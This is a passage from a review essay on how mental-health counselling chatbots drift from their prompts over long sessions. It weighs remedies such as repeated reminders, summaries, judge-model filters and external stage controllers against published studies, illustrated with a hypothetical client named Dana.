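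The scores also depend heavily on the judge model. Four licensed psychologists reviewed 48 transcripts, or 0.6% of the total. Their agreement with the judge on effectiveness was moderate, at 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Recorded sessions with human counsellors scored 3.28 for effectiveness and 3.97 for empathy, well below the simulated sessions from the full system. This gap may not reflect a real difference in quality, because the judge may give higher scores to the tidier conversations that language models write.

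Tracking the client's state also risks introducing invented facts, because the model can only guess the client's emotions and goals from the conversation. If it inferred that Dana wanted her manager's approval, it would choose its next techniques to fit, even if she had never said so. When the model updates the client's background, its prompt also bars it from overwriting existing entries, so an early error could last all session. Nguyen and colleagues did not count invented facts.

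### Reasoning models in longer conversations

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which might help them keep a conversation coherent. *Reasoning Is Not All You Need* (Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues, 2025) tested two early ones, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, in 2,284 simulated conversations. GPT-4o played patients based on case studies from medical exams, and the reasoning models had to gather information, offer a diagnosis, discuss what to do and respond to the patient's emotions. This is closer to a medical consultation than to a course of therapy.

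In conversations where R1 sent 10 to 15 messages, its rate of exactly correct diagnoses was about 30% lower than in those where it sent about five, and its score for explaining the patient's risk was 13% lower. The declines for o1 were smaller, at 5% for explaining risk and 8% for explaining the benefits of treatment.

However, both models' scores for covering the stages in a sensible order improved as conversations got longer. A separate step decided when to move to the next stage and forced a move after five turns, which may have kept the order intact while the content got worse. In that case, Dana's session would go through every stage on time but work on the wrong thought.

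Chandra and colleagues didn't assign conversation lengths at random. Cases that were harder to diagnose probably also took more messages, so although longer conversations went worse, the results don't show that length was the reason.

### How much newer models have improved

Laban's team later repeated their test with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the accuracy loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. But the test measures how well models combine scattered information, which isn't quite the same as following a standing rule.

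*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow standing rules about form and style, such as answering in at most 100 words, over 50 turns. Across 11 models, accuracy fell between the first turn and the last by an average of 26% with a single rule, 38% with three rules set at the start, and 63% when the user added the three rules one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% with one rule, 25% with three at the start, and 40% with rules added one at a time. Most of the others were open models, some of them small, so the averages are a poor guide to how the strongest systems perform.

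The steep decline with added rules is a risk for developers who patch a prompt during a session. If a chatbot starts with a rule against diagnosis, then receives one against advice and later one about homework, it may follow all three less reliably than if it had received them together.

In tests, stronger models differ in how much they drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) measures whether a model's manner changes in long coding sessions. In a September 2026 extension, GPT-6 hardly drifted, Claude Opus 5 drifted most and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between. In the main analysis, the drift was already present a tenth of the way through a session and then declined slightly, which doesn't fit the idea that a prompt gradually loses its effect.

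*ToolTurns* (2026), a November test of models that use software tools, also found the largest drop early. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 74.7% of opening requests and 68.6% of second follow-ups, with most of the decline at the first follow-up. The researchers caution that their judge model didn't receive evidence from earlier requests, which may have affected the scores. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), the best model, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in only 41.1% of the long-dialogue tasks. That figure reflects the difficulty of the tasks as well as their length.

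Training can remove much of the problem, at least on narrow tasks. The method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75% to 100% of the performance lost when maths problems were given in pieces.

The problem has therefore shrunk, but more in some models than in others. The difference between GPT-6 and Opus 5 shows that a recent release date doesn't guarantee that a model will keep following its instructions. None of these tests of newer models involved counselling, so a developer would need to test the exact model in use, with the real system prompt and sessions as long as Dana's.

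### Repeating the rules

The easiest remedy is to repeat the rules to the model during the conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models each played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) talking to a friend. Judge models rated from 0 to 54 how strongly the student's symptoms showed.

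Without any reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the student had almost stopped showing symptoms. Repeating the full description slowed the decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder to follow the system prompt slowed it by 22% to 27%. Overall, reminders worked equally well whether they came on a fixed schedule or only after the software detected drift.

The benefit of repetition faded quickly. When the full description was repeated on a fixed schedule, scores rose slightly over intervals that included a repetition and fell by about five points over those that didn't, perhaps because each repetition stayed in the prompt for only one reply. This supports including the rules in the prompt for every reply, although five repetitions helped only a little more than three.

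A specific correction worked much better. A monitor model compared the student's recent behaviour with the target and wrote a short instruction about what had changed, which slowed the decline by 87%. For Dana, the correction might read: "The last two replies gave sleep advice. Ask what she thought when the latest email arrived." The monitor had an advantage that a counselling system lacks, because it received ratings on the same symptom items that the researchers used to measure success.

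Playing a student with ADHD is also further from a model's normal behaviour than playing a counsellor, so the percentages may not apply to counselling chatbots. A counsellor model may drift less, or its drift may be harder to notice because helpful advice looks normal coming from a counsellor.

Making the model restate the rules is less promising. Kruthof added two checkpoints at which the models had to return to the original brief, but this reduced violations for only some of them. The models could already recite the constraints, so restating them provided little new information.

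SuDoSys rebuilds its instruction at every turn, which keeps the current stage's rules close to the client's latest message. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a general system that stores standing instructions separately and adds them to each new prompt. In its printed example, the model must begin every reply with the letter r. It follows the rule in the first turn, breaks it in the fourth and follows it again in the tenth, while the ordinary version still breaks it in the tenth. One example proves little about the method, but the failure in the fourth turn shows that a model can break a rule even when the rule is in its prompt.

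Repeating the client's facts has a similar, partial effect. When Laban and colleagues repeated everything the user had said so far at each turn, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 when it received the whole task at once. The repetition left the model's earlier replies in the context, including any wrong guesses.

### Summaries and fresh contexts

A summary can remove those guesses along with most of the text. A shorter prompt may itself help, since Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found that 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. But Li and colleagues' experiment with padded replies suggests that what the summary leaves out matters more than how short it is.

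The Decoder reports that when a conversation goes wrong, Laban's team recommends having the model summarise all the user's requests, then starting a new chat from the summary. The team's experiment supports this advice, since models given the pieces of a task in one message performed about 95% as well as they did with the original wording.

In that experiment, however, the collected message was complete and correct. A summary of a therapy session may be incomplete or wrong, and in *DMT-CBT* replies based on such notes often contained errors. If the summary includes a false claim that Dana's last boss fired her, the error is harder to detect in a fresh context because the original conversation is no longer there to check against. The software should therefore keep the full transcript outside the prompt and build the summary from Dana's own messages where it can.

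A summary also has to keep some of the chatbot's words. If the chatbot proposed opening one email on Thursday and Dana replied "OK, I'll try that", a summary made only from her words would omit the homework she agreed to.

In a structured treatment, the natural place for a fresh start is the beginning of a new stage. The new prompt could contain the permanent rules, the instruction for that stage, the session goal and the relevant entries from the client record. It would leave out the old stage's instructions and the detour about caffeine. *SEQUOR* offers indirect support, since accuracy returned to its starting level whenever a new rule replaced an old one. Accuracy then fell faster than before, with the old conversation still in the context, so a new instruction alone may not help for long.

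None of these experiments tested starting each stage of therapy with a fresh context. Doing so could make the change between stages abrupt. If Dana has just written that she feels stupid for being afraid of an email, and the new stage opens with a cheerful explanation of how to weigh evidence, she may feel that the chatbot has stopped listening. Copying the last few exchanges into the new context would make that less likely, but it would also copy any mistakes in them.

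## Checks and controls outside the prompt

Reminders and fresh contexts still rely on the counsellor model to follow the rules. Developers can also add controls outside its prompt, such as a filter that checks each reply before the client sees it and a separate stage controller that decides which part of the treatment comes next. In Dana's session, the filter might stop a reply that mentions a previous boss, while the controller would keep sending the instructions for the stage about her emails.

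### A filter for every reply

Waaler and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering an Informational Chatbot for Education on Mental Health*, built such a filter, which they call the critical analysis filter, for a chatbot that teaches people about schizophrenia. The chatbot runs on GPT-4 and takes its information from a manual of about 12,000 words published by a European patients' organisation.

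The researchers divided the manual into 28 sections, and the system prompt contains only a short description of each. When a user asks how doctors diagnose schizophrenia, the chatbot first requests the relevant section. Software inserts the text into the conversation, and the chatbot writes an answer that cites it. The software removes sections the chatbot no longer refers to, which keeps the prompt short.

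One judge model in the filter compares the draft with the section it cites. Another looks for claims without a citation, and a third checks the tone and whether the chatbot has taken on a role it shouldn't have, such as therapist. Waaler and colleagues considered using a single judge for everything, but the verdicts matched human ones much better when each judge had a narrow task.

Each judge accepts the draft, issues a warning or rejects it. The first set of judges runs on GPT-3.5, a cheaper and weaker model. If any of them objects, a second set running on GPT-4 reviews the draft and explains its verdict in a sentence or two. The chatbot receives these explanations as feedback to make it less likely to repeat the mistake. If a GPT-4 judge rejects the draft, another GPT-4 prompt also edits it, for instance by adding advice to check the information with a therapist.

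This arrangement saves money but limits what the filter can catch. The GPT-4 judges receive only drafts that a GPT-3.5 judge has flagged, so they can correct a false alarm but can't find an error that the first set missed. For example, if the first set flags 80% of faulty drafts and the second confirms 90% of those, the filter catches 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of faulty drafts. The second set also reduces false alarms. If the first set wrongly flags 10% of sound drafts and the second confirms a fifth of those flags, only 2% of sound drafts remain flagged.

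The researchers first counted a claim as supported only if it restated the manual or followed logically from it, but the manual's informal language made that rule unworkable. Their final rule allows some common knowledge. If the manual states that exercise helps regulate mood, the chatbot may say that exercise could help with symptoms of depression, but not that it cures depression. The chatbot may also go beyond the manual if the claim is uncontroversial and relevant, and the chatbot tells the user that it has no source and encourages them to check.

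### The test on drifting conversations

To test the filter, Waaler and colleagues first talked to the chatbot with the filter off until it began to drift. It began acting as an expert on social activism in one conversation, on social interaction in another, and on diet in the third. All three subjects are close to topics in the manual, which makes this kind of drift easy to start and hard to notice.

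GPT-4 then took over as the user and asked four more questions meant to draw out detailed advice on the forbidden subject. The researchers ran three such conversations from each starting point with the filter on and three with it off, which gave 36 replies per condition.

Three raters scored every reply from 0 to 4. A reply that the manual supported got all four points. Otherwise, the chatbot earned two points for admitting that the manual didn't support its advice and two for encouraging the user to verify it. If it failed to do one of these, it could still earn a point by trying to return to a permitted topic.

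Of the 36 replies, 3 (8%) were acceptable without the filter and 29 (81%) with it. The abstract misprints the 29 as 7. It also gives the pass mark as 2, although the counts match a pass mark of 3. Based on the paper's scores, a pass mark of 2 would give 8 acceptable replies without the filter and 30 with it, so the improvement is large either way.

The filter didn't prevent every lapse. Five of the nine filtered conversations included at least one reply that scored 0. The chatbot recovered in three of them and ended the other two on a 0. Without the filter, all nine conversations ended on a 0 or a 2.

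However, a chatbot can get a high score even when it goes off topic. In the paper's example of a perfect score, the user asks which questions would show that they are paying attention to someone. The chatbot recommends open-ended questions, admits that the manual doesn't support this advice and suggests checking with a professional. The answer is honest, but it is still social advice from a chatbot that is supposed to explain schizophrenia. By the same standard, Dana's sleep tips would be acceptable if the chatbot added those two disclaimers. The test is therefore better evidence that the filter made the chatbot admit when it left its sources than that it kept the chatbot on topic.

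The filter also had an advantage because it adds the disclaimers that raise the score. The person who wrote the prompts also designed the test, and the researchers had tuned the judges on scenarios similar to those in it, both of which they acknowledge as problems. The 36 replies came from only three starting points, and the tests ran in May 2024 on models that are now far out of date. The researchers also didn't test the checking, the feedback and the editing separately, so it isn't clear which helped most.

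A filter can also do harm by objecting to good replies. Waaler and colleagues checked for this with ten ordinary questions, which GPT-3.5 wrote in the role of someone newly diagnosed with schizophrenia. The filter issued a warning about one answer and changed another, and most of the raters agreed with it both times. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a filter that wrongly flagged one good reply in ten would still raise no false alarms on the other eight answers about 43% of the time.

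### Adapting the filter to counselling

A counselling chatbot's judges would have to rely on Dana's client record and messages, since there is no manual about her. Suppose the counsellor model drafts this reply: "Your last boss fired you, so of course you're terrified. Cutting down on caffeine should help you sleep." The three judges might handle it as follows.

| Judge | Question | Verdict on the draft |
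|---|---|---|
| Sources | Do Dana's own words support each fact that the reply takes from the record? | Nothing to compare, because the draft cites no entry |
| Unsupported claims | Does the reply state anything else about Dana as fact? | Reject: she has mentioned neither a firing nor terror |
| Role and stage | Does the reply do the work of the current stage? | Reject: sleep advice doesn't help to find the automatic thought |

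An edited reply might be "You've been leaving his emails unread. What goes through your mind when you see his name?" This kind of editing goes further than that of the critic in Park and colleagues' PsyProbe, which could change only the question in a draft.

The disclaimers wouldn't transfer so well, because Dana can't ask a doctor to verify a claim about her own feelings. The closest equivalent is to turn the claim into a question for her.

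Therapy is also a harder subject for a filter. Waaler and colleagues found that their chatbot kept to its sources far more easily on medication than on social stigma, and they expect the method to work best with concrete facts. A judge can easily establish that Dana never mentioned a firing, but it would have more trouble deciding whether her words justify a guess that she fears criticism.

### Taking the stage decision away from the model

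A filter still lets the counsellor model choose what to attempt in each reply. In *Balancing Personalization and Protocol Fidelity*, Devilee, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose limiting that choice. In their design, Protocol-Guided Dialogue, separate software contains the treatment's phases, the actions allowed in each phase and the conditions for moving to the next. The language model only writes the dialogue within those limits.

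Devilee and colleagues argue that a prompt cannot enforce a protocol, because an instruction makes some replies less likely without ruling any out. Filtering the output for harmful content doesn't solve the problem either, because the filter would let through a kind, harmless reply that comes at the wrong time in a phased treatment.

Strictly speaking, they are right. But experiments are needed to find out how often a particular model breaks a particular rule, and a low enough failure rate might be acceptable for some rules.

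The paper's example is Competitive Memory Training (COMET), a seven-phase cognitive behavioural treatment for low self-esteem. The client first identifies a negative belief about themselves. In the second phase they recall memories that contradict it, and in the next two they strengthen those memories with imagery, music, posture and facial expression. They wait until the fifth phase to bring the positive self-image into situations that make them insecure. They then practise directing their attention to positive things and use what they have learned in daily life.

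Suppose Dana is using COMET to work on the belief that she is incompetent, and she has reached the second phase. The four levels of control in Protocol-Guided Dialogue would apply to her roughly like this:

| Level | What it controls | In Dana's second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Role | What kind of system the chatbot is, how far it may personalise the treatment and when it must stop | It guides COMET exercises and doesn't diagnose |
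| 1: Phase | What the chatbot may and may not do now | It asks for memories of doing something well and helps her put them into words, but doesn't connect them to her manager's emails |
| 2: State | When the treatment may move on | It stays in this phase until she has described one specific memory |
| 3: Audit | What the software records | It logs the phase, each decision to stay or move on, and the reason |

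The ban on mentioning her manager's emails shows why the order of the phases matters. The emails would be ideal to practise with in the fifth phase, but in the second they might bring back the feeling of incompetence before she has a memory strong enough to compete with it.

The condition at level 2 is hypothetical, because the paper doesn't give a test for when any of the phases is complete. Most systems would have to use another language model, or a score like the one in DeepSAGE, to check whether Dana's memory is specific enough.

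The levels also differ in how much they can enforce. Ordinary software can keep the fifth phase's instructions out of the prompt until the level 2 condition is met, and it can log every decision. At level 1, it can supply the right rules, but the counsellor model still has to follow them. Devilee and colleagues' argument about prompts therefore applies to part of their own solution. A filter could check each draft against the phase's rules, but it would probably rely on language models too.

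### Complexity and rigidity

Devilee and colleagues discuss several objections to their design, including that fully scripted chatbots already offer firm control and are easier to validate, so a layer of rules around a language model adds complexity for little benefit. They reply that a language model is already complex in ways nobody can inspect, and that moving the treatment rules into separate software at least makes those rules visible.

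This is a good argument for the log. If Dana reached the fifth phase too early, a clinician could look up when the software moved her on and why. It is a less convincing argument for the whole system, because the language model is no easier to inspect than before and the new layer may add faults of its own.

Another objection is that strict rules can exclude the reply that would suit the client best, and that young people may stop trusting a chatbot that feels too directive. Devilee and colleagues answer that good therapy is guided anyway, and that the layer should regulate when its restrictions apply. This concedes much of the objection, because deciding when to relax a rule takes clinical judgement, and they don't explain how the layer would be given that judgement.

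A fixed set of options can fail badly, as DeepSAGE shows. Zhang and colleagues tested its policy on messages about suicidal thoughts, assault and possible medical emergencies. Each time, the policy selected the option of exploring the client's unhelpful thoughts, because none of its seven options was to refer the person to human help.

Devilee and colleagues accept that their design can't guarantee that a treatment works, but they call the design a necessary condition for clinical reliability, which is a strong claim for a position paper without an experiment.

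*A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots* (Boit and Patil, 2025) proposes a broader set of layers called MIND-SAFE. The system first checks the client's message for signs of acute danger, before the language model is involved. If the risk score is too high, it gives an emergency response instead of a model-written reply. Otherwise, it supplements the prompt with information about the client and material from established therapies. A filter checks the model's output, and therapists oversee the system over time.

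The early check is sensible because it doesn't rely on the counsellor model to recognise an emergency during an exercise. The client database is riskier because, to protect privacy, it stores conclusions, such as "tends to exhibit social anxiety", without the client's own words to check them against. Boit and Patil suggest comparing the framework with a simpler chatbot, but they haven't tested it.

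### Comparing prompts with external control

A fair comparison would keep the model, treatment and kind of memory the same and change only what controls the stages. Several 2026 studies come close, and most of their results favour external control, but each also changed something else.

Zhang and colleagues' tests with simulated clients are the closest match. Giving GPT-4o mini one stage at a time instead of the whole protocol greatly raised its goal score, but that score came from the controller's own formula. On other measures, the advantage was smaller or disappeared. With the controller, anxious clients disclosed slightly more about themselves (0.49 against 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1), as did depressed clients (0.31 against 0.28).

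For depressed clients, the estimated fall in distress was twice as large with the whole protocol in the prompt (0.76) as with the controller (0.38). This shows that a system can complete more of its stages without making the client feel better, but not that the controller would harm real people, because a model estimated distress from the wording of simulated clients. The prompt-only version also relied partly on software outside the prompt, which prevented it from going back or skipping a stage.

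*Structure Matters* compared the two approaches by having 66 Farsi speakers each use one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o for eight days. Two of the chatbots taught the Self-Attachment Technique, in which people learn to comfort an imagined version of themselves as a child. One of these used software with 12 states to control the conversation, and the other had the same prompts merged into one long prompt. The third chatbot was GPT-4o with minimal instructions.

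Users rated the chatbot with external control as more natural than the one with the merged prompt (3.96 against 3.04 out of 5). They also reported fewer off-topic replies from it (1.73 against 2.30, where lower is better), though that difference could easily be chance. The chatbot with minimal instructions scored 2.00 for off-topic replies, so adding the therapy in one long prompt didn't reduce them.

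Unlike the merged prompt, the version with external control also had a long-term memory and chose exercises to suit each user. Its messages were much shorter too, averaging 230 characters instead of 409, which alone might make a chatbot seem more natural. The study therefore can't show how much controlling the stages contributed.

The largest comparison is *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). It tested a product from the company Limbic that adds a layer of clinical reasoning to a general language model. In a randomised trial, 227 people had a live session with a standalone model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), the same model with the layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing which type of session each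 came from.

According to the company's summary, models with the layer scored 43% higher on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale than models without it, with similar improvements for all four models. The models with the layer also scored higher than the human therapists. These results are much better evidence than a test with simulated clients and an AI judge, although they come from the company that sells the layer.

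The cause of the improvement is less clear. Limbic's *Our Science* describes the layer as proprietary technology that sits between the user and the language model. The trial added the whole layer at once, so it can't separate the effect of controlling the stages from that of better clinical reasoning within each stage. The result also depends on how much guidance the standalone models had, because a model with a careful CBT prompt would be harder to outperform than one with a general instruction to help.

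Limbic also analysed 19,674 conversations from its app. Of the users most exposed to the layer, 52% recovered, compared with 33% of those less exposed. But the layer is most active in structured therapy sessions, and people who are already doing better may be more willing to complete those. Unlike the trial, this comparison can't rule out that explanation for the difference in recovery.

The breakup chatbot in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* uses a simpler external control. At each turn, one call to Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the reply, and a parallel call checks the last three exchanges for five milestones, such as whether the user has questioned a limiting belief. The developers separated the two tasks partly because a model that has to both comfort and challenge a user tends to default to comforting. In a trial with 254 adults, distress after a week had fallen about 5.4 points more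 in the chatbot group than in the control group. But the control group had no chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the second call made a difference.

External control may be most useful for the parts of therapy that models tend to leave out. *TherapyGym* (2026) tested eight models as CBT therapists with ten simulated patients. All of them, including GPT-5, struggled to set an agenda and assign homework. A controller could schedule both. But the conversations had only five exchanges, which left little time for homework, and another model did the scoring.

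### When the judge makes the same mistake

A second model is less useful as a check if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose the counsellor model misses 10% of errors when it checks its own work, and a judge model also misses 10%. If their misses are independent, only 1% of errors get past both. If the judge was trained on similar text and has the same weaknesses, it may miss nearly all the errors that the counsellor model missed, which would leave the total close to 10%.

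Witte (2025) shows how such a system can favour its own replies. Language models played a therapist, an expert who revised the therapist's replies, and a client who rated them. On transcripts of real therapy, the client model often rated the model-written replies above the human therapist's. It gave its highest ratings to replies revised with a model's feedback. The revisions may have been better, but the models may also just favour the same kind of reply. A long, warm and tidy reply could get high ratings from every model in the system and still be wrong for Dana.

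A developer can reduce this problem by using a judge from another company and testing it on errors that clinicians have labelled. It also helps to ask the judge for evidence instead of an opinion. If it must quote the message in which Dana mentioned being fired, it is less likely to accept the claim just because it sounds plausible, and ordinary software can check that the quotation exists. This works for facts about the client, but no quotation can prove that a question was well timed.

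### The right label on poor work

A correct stage label doesn't guarantee good counselling, as Dana's misplaced reassurance showed. In COMET's second phase, the counsellor model could ask Dana for a memory she is proud of, accept "I suppose I finished a report once" and praise it warmly. The log would show the correct phase and a completed task, even though the memory is probably too weak to compete with her belief that she is incompetent.

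*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* proposes a benchmark in which a model must decide whether each piece of dialogue fits the current phase. The paper also cites a system that analysed recordings of 308 real therapy sessions and located the required parts of prolonged exposure to within about five seconds on average. That would be very useful for finding a missing step, but it doesn't measure how well the therapist carried out each exercise.

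A fidelity scale for the particular treatment can reveal more. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* used one to rate complete sessions, much as it would be used for a human therapist. The ratings showed which parts of the treatment the chatbot delivered properly and which remained weak. The paper also cautions that fluent therapeutic language doesn't necessarily come with sound clinical judgement. Software could apply such a scale after every session, but someone would still have to check that its ratings agreed with those of experienced clinicians.

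### Delay and cost

The client has to wait for any check that runs before the reply is sent. With Waaler and colleagues' filter, a single answer could require nine model calls: one to request a section of the manual, one to write the draft, three for the first set of judges, three for the second and one for the edit. Even if the judges in each set run at the same time, the calls take five steps in a row. At two seconds per step, the client would wait ten seconds instead of the four needed for the request and the draft. The edit can also introduce new mistakes, and checking the reply again would take even longer.

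A filter also prevents the reply from appearing as the model writes it, because the judges check the complete text. Ten seconds of silence after Dana writes something painful could feel like disapproval. Users of the breakup chatbot often asked for changes to its pace and response time, even though its second call runs in parallel.

The extra model calls cause most of the delay, because the rules themselves run quickly. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes a controller for telecom customer support that takes about 66 microseconds per step. When the state of the conversation already determines what to send, the controller sends a fixed message without calling the model. A counselling chatbot could do the same for a homework reminder or an explanation of its limits. The reply would be faster, and the model couldn't invent anything in it. But fixed messages would sound impersonal for most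 of Dana's session.

Developers can also choose which checks must finish before the user sees a reply. While Dana reads the reply, a judge can decide whether she has finished a stage, as long as the result is ready before her next message. But a check for invented facts, such as a made-up boss, has to finish before she sees the reply.

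## Tests with clinicians and users

Tests with people can reveal faults that simulated clients and judge models miss, but they can miss faults too. Dana could find a conversation relevant and kind without knowing which questions the treatment required. A clinician who read the transcript would probably notice a missing question, but couldn't tell from one transcript how often the chatbot leaves it out.

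### An expert script in the prompt

*Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (Sun, de Wit and colleagues, 2025) compared four chatbots that encourage physical activity. Fifteen research associates with degrees in clinical or health psychology first wrote 1,876 lines of dialogue on 26 topics, such as setting a goal or coping with bad weather. They used techniques from motivational interviewing and CBT and arranged the lines in branching trees, so that the client's answer to each question determines the next one.

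One chatbot followed fixed rules and could send only the scripted lines. The other three used an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The plain version had a short prompt that gave it a therapist's role, named the therapy and described the topic. The prompted version also received the full script for the topic, with instructions to find the branch that fitted the conversation, go through it one level at a time and stay close to it if the client said something unexpected. For the last version, the researchers fine-tuned the model, training it further on the scripts.

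Forty-three adults talked to all four chatbots in varying order and rated each from 1 to 5. The researchers also measured how many of the scripted questions each chatbot asked and how many topics reached a natural end.

| Chatbot | Scripted questions asked | Topics completed | Relevance | Motivational interviewing, as users perceived it | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 98.8% | 100% | 3.26 | 3.13 | 2.53 |
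| Plain GPT-4o | 12.6% | 85.7% | 3.09 | 3.13 | 2.99 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 70.2% | 71.4% | 3.38 | 3.31 | 2.94 |
| GPT-4o with the script in its prompt | 96.4% | 97.6% | 3.39 | 3.74 | 3.07 |

With the script in its prompt, GPT-4o asked nearly as many of the experts' questions as a rule-based chatbot that could only ask those questions. Participants rated GPT-4o significantly higher for empathy, for motivational interviewing and for how motivated they felt to change. This is good evidence that a detailed prompt can keep a model to a sequence of questions without making it sound mechanical.

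The plain model's score of 12.6% looks worse than it was, because the model had never received the scripted questions and could match them only by coincidence. It may have asked good questions of its own.

The ratings suggest that users can't be relied on to detect drift. The rule-based chatbot asked nearly eight times as many of the experts' questions as the plain model, yet participants gave both chatbots identical scores for motivational interviewing, and their relevance scores didn't differ significantly. The questionnaire measured impressions, such as whether the chatbot had helped people talk about changing their behaviour, and a fluent chatbot can give that impression without following the treatment.

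Participants could also ask the two chatbots trained on or prompted with the script questions that it didn't cover. One person wrote that the prompted version answered such questions correctly and could then "go back to previous talk", which Dana's chatbot failed to do after giving its sleep tips. But the paper doesn't report how often the prompted chatbot returned to the topic, so this is one satisfied user's account.

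The conversations were also very short. The online session fit four conversations and four questionnaires into 30 minutes, which left less than eight minutes per chatbot. Nobody reached the fiftieth message, by which point a prompt might have weakened. More than half of the participants were between 18 and 24, and they had come to try out chatbots, not to get help with a problem like Dana's.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

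Sun and colleagues conclude that prompting worked better than fine-tuning. The prompted version scored significantly higher for language, engagement, motivational interviewing and motivation to change, while scores for relevance and empathy were nearly the same. The two versions differed more clearly in their behaviour than in their ratings. The fine-tuned model missed about 30% of the scripted questions and completed fewer topics than even the plain model.

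The paper's abstract says both scripted models outperformed the other chatbots. This overstates the results for the fine-tuned scripted model, which significantly outperformed the rule-based chatbot only on empathy, as did the plain model.

The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the model less able to adapt when participants left the script. A simpler explanation is that the versions' prompts differed. The prompted version was given the script at every turn, while the fine-tuned version was given the same short prompt as the plain model and had to reproduce the script from its training on fewer than 2,000 lines.

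The result therefore shows that giving a model the script works better than expecting it to have memorised it, but not that training is a poor way to teach rules. Lee and colleagues' STEPPER combines the two, since it is trained to follow a plan that it receives before each reply. A fairer comparison would have included a fine-tuned model with the script in its prompt.

### Using less of the script

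The experts had to write a lot for a conversation about exercise, about 72 lines per topic. Sun and colleagues therefore tried a version that needs only the topics, the key questions and some advice, which came to 704 lines, or 37.5% of the original.

To reply, this chatbot first has a model decide whether to ask a question, reflect or give advice, then uses another call to a model to write the reply. The second step paraphrases one of the experts' lines for a question or advice, but writes reflections freely. In Dana's session, the first step might choose "question", and the second might turn the scripted "What went through your mind?" into "What went through your mind when his email arrived?" The printed prompt for the second step has no place for the experts' lines, so it isn't clear how the model receives them.

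The researchers let the model write reflections freely because they consider them less risky than questions and advice. That may be true for a chatbot that promotes walking, but in counselling, invented facts about the client fit most naturally into reflections. A model attempting a reflection might write, "That dread makes sense after growing up with such a critical father", and this design would leave it unchecked even if the client had said nothing about their father.

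It is also uncertain how well the models choose a counselling strategy. In a preliminary test on transcripts of motivational interviewing, GPT-4's choice matched the human counsellor's 50% of the time in one collection and 34% in another, where a single reply could combine several strategies. A fine-tuned GPT-4o matched 64% and 47% of the time. Sun and colleagues reasonably point out that more than one strategy can suit a given moment, but a developer would still want to know how many mismatches were mistakes.

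Twenty-one people took part in a ten-day test of the shorter script. Everyone used the rule-based chatbot for five days and one of the two GPT-4o chatbots for the other five. Relevance averaged 4.09 with the shorter script and 4.00 with the full one, and perceived motivational interviewing averaged 3.90 and 3.83. None of the differences between the two scripts was significant.

With only about ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference, so "no significant difference" doesn't mean the shorter script is just as good. The published results also leave out the most informative measure from the first study, the share of scripted questions each chatbot asked. Without it, nobody can tell whether the model kept to the experts' plan over the ten days or people simply liked talking to it.

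Participants' motivation to exercise rose over five days with all three chatbots, from 3.74 to between 4.07 and 4.14. The three had very different amounts of freedom, so the rise is weak evidence of whether any of them followed its rules. Neither study counted invented facts.

### Fifteen kinds of violation

Clinicians look for different things than users do. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) worked for 18 months with seven peer counsellors from an online support service. The counsellors, who had training in CBT but were not licensed psychologists, wrote CBT prompts for several models, including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They tested the prompts on themselves in 110 sessions and met weekly to discuss what had gone wrong.

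The researchers also built 27 simulated sessions from published transcripts of real people talking to human peer counsellors. A prompted model wrote the counsellor's replies, and three licensed psychologists assessed them. The researchers listed 15 kinds of ethical violation, based on the weekly discussions and the psychologists' assessments. Some concern discrimination or crises, but several involve the faults that prompt rules are supposed to prevent.

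The first is ignored context: the models lost track of thoughts that a client had disclosed earlier in the same session. In one simulated session, a client from the Global South had broken family rules and felt sad at seeing her mother hurt. The chatbot told her that other people's actions don't define her worth. The reply contains no invented fact, but it addresses a problem she hadn't raised instead of the one she had described.

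The models made several kinds of unsupported interpretation. They repeatedly labelled quite different thoughts as black-and-white thinking, a standard CBT term for seeing only extremes. A CBT prompt may encourage this, because a model that must find a thinking error will tend to find one. The psychologists complained that the models followed the method closely but couldn't adapt it to the person. A chatbot told one peer counsellor that her own actions were contributing to her mental health problems. Such claims, which the paper calls gaslighting, state a cause as fact when the client has given no evidence for it.

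A rule against invented facts can miss replies that clinicians object to. One client said she felt that her father wished she had never been born, and that she was a burden. The chatbot reflected this back as a painful feeling that her father "might wish you'd not been born". All three psychologists objected that it had reinforced a harmful belief instead of helping her question it. Everything in the reply came from the client, and the chatbot presented the belief as a feeling, so a filter that compared the reply with her words would have let it through. Catching it would take a rule about what the current stage requires, such as asking what makes her think so.

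Control of the conversation was another problem. The models wrote long replies and proposed solutions before asking for details, a complaint therapists also made in Scholich and colleagues' study. One psychologist found the result "more like a lecture than a therapy session". Lecturing affects the agenda as well as the tone. If the chatbot writes four paragraphs about thinking errors, Dana may reply only to the last one, and the question about her manager's email gets dropped.

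### What prompting did and did not change

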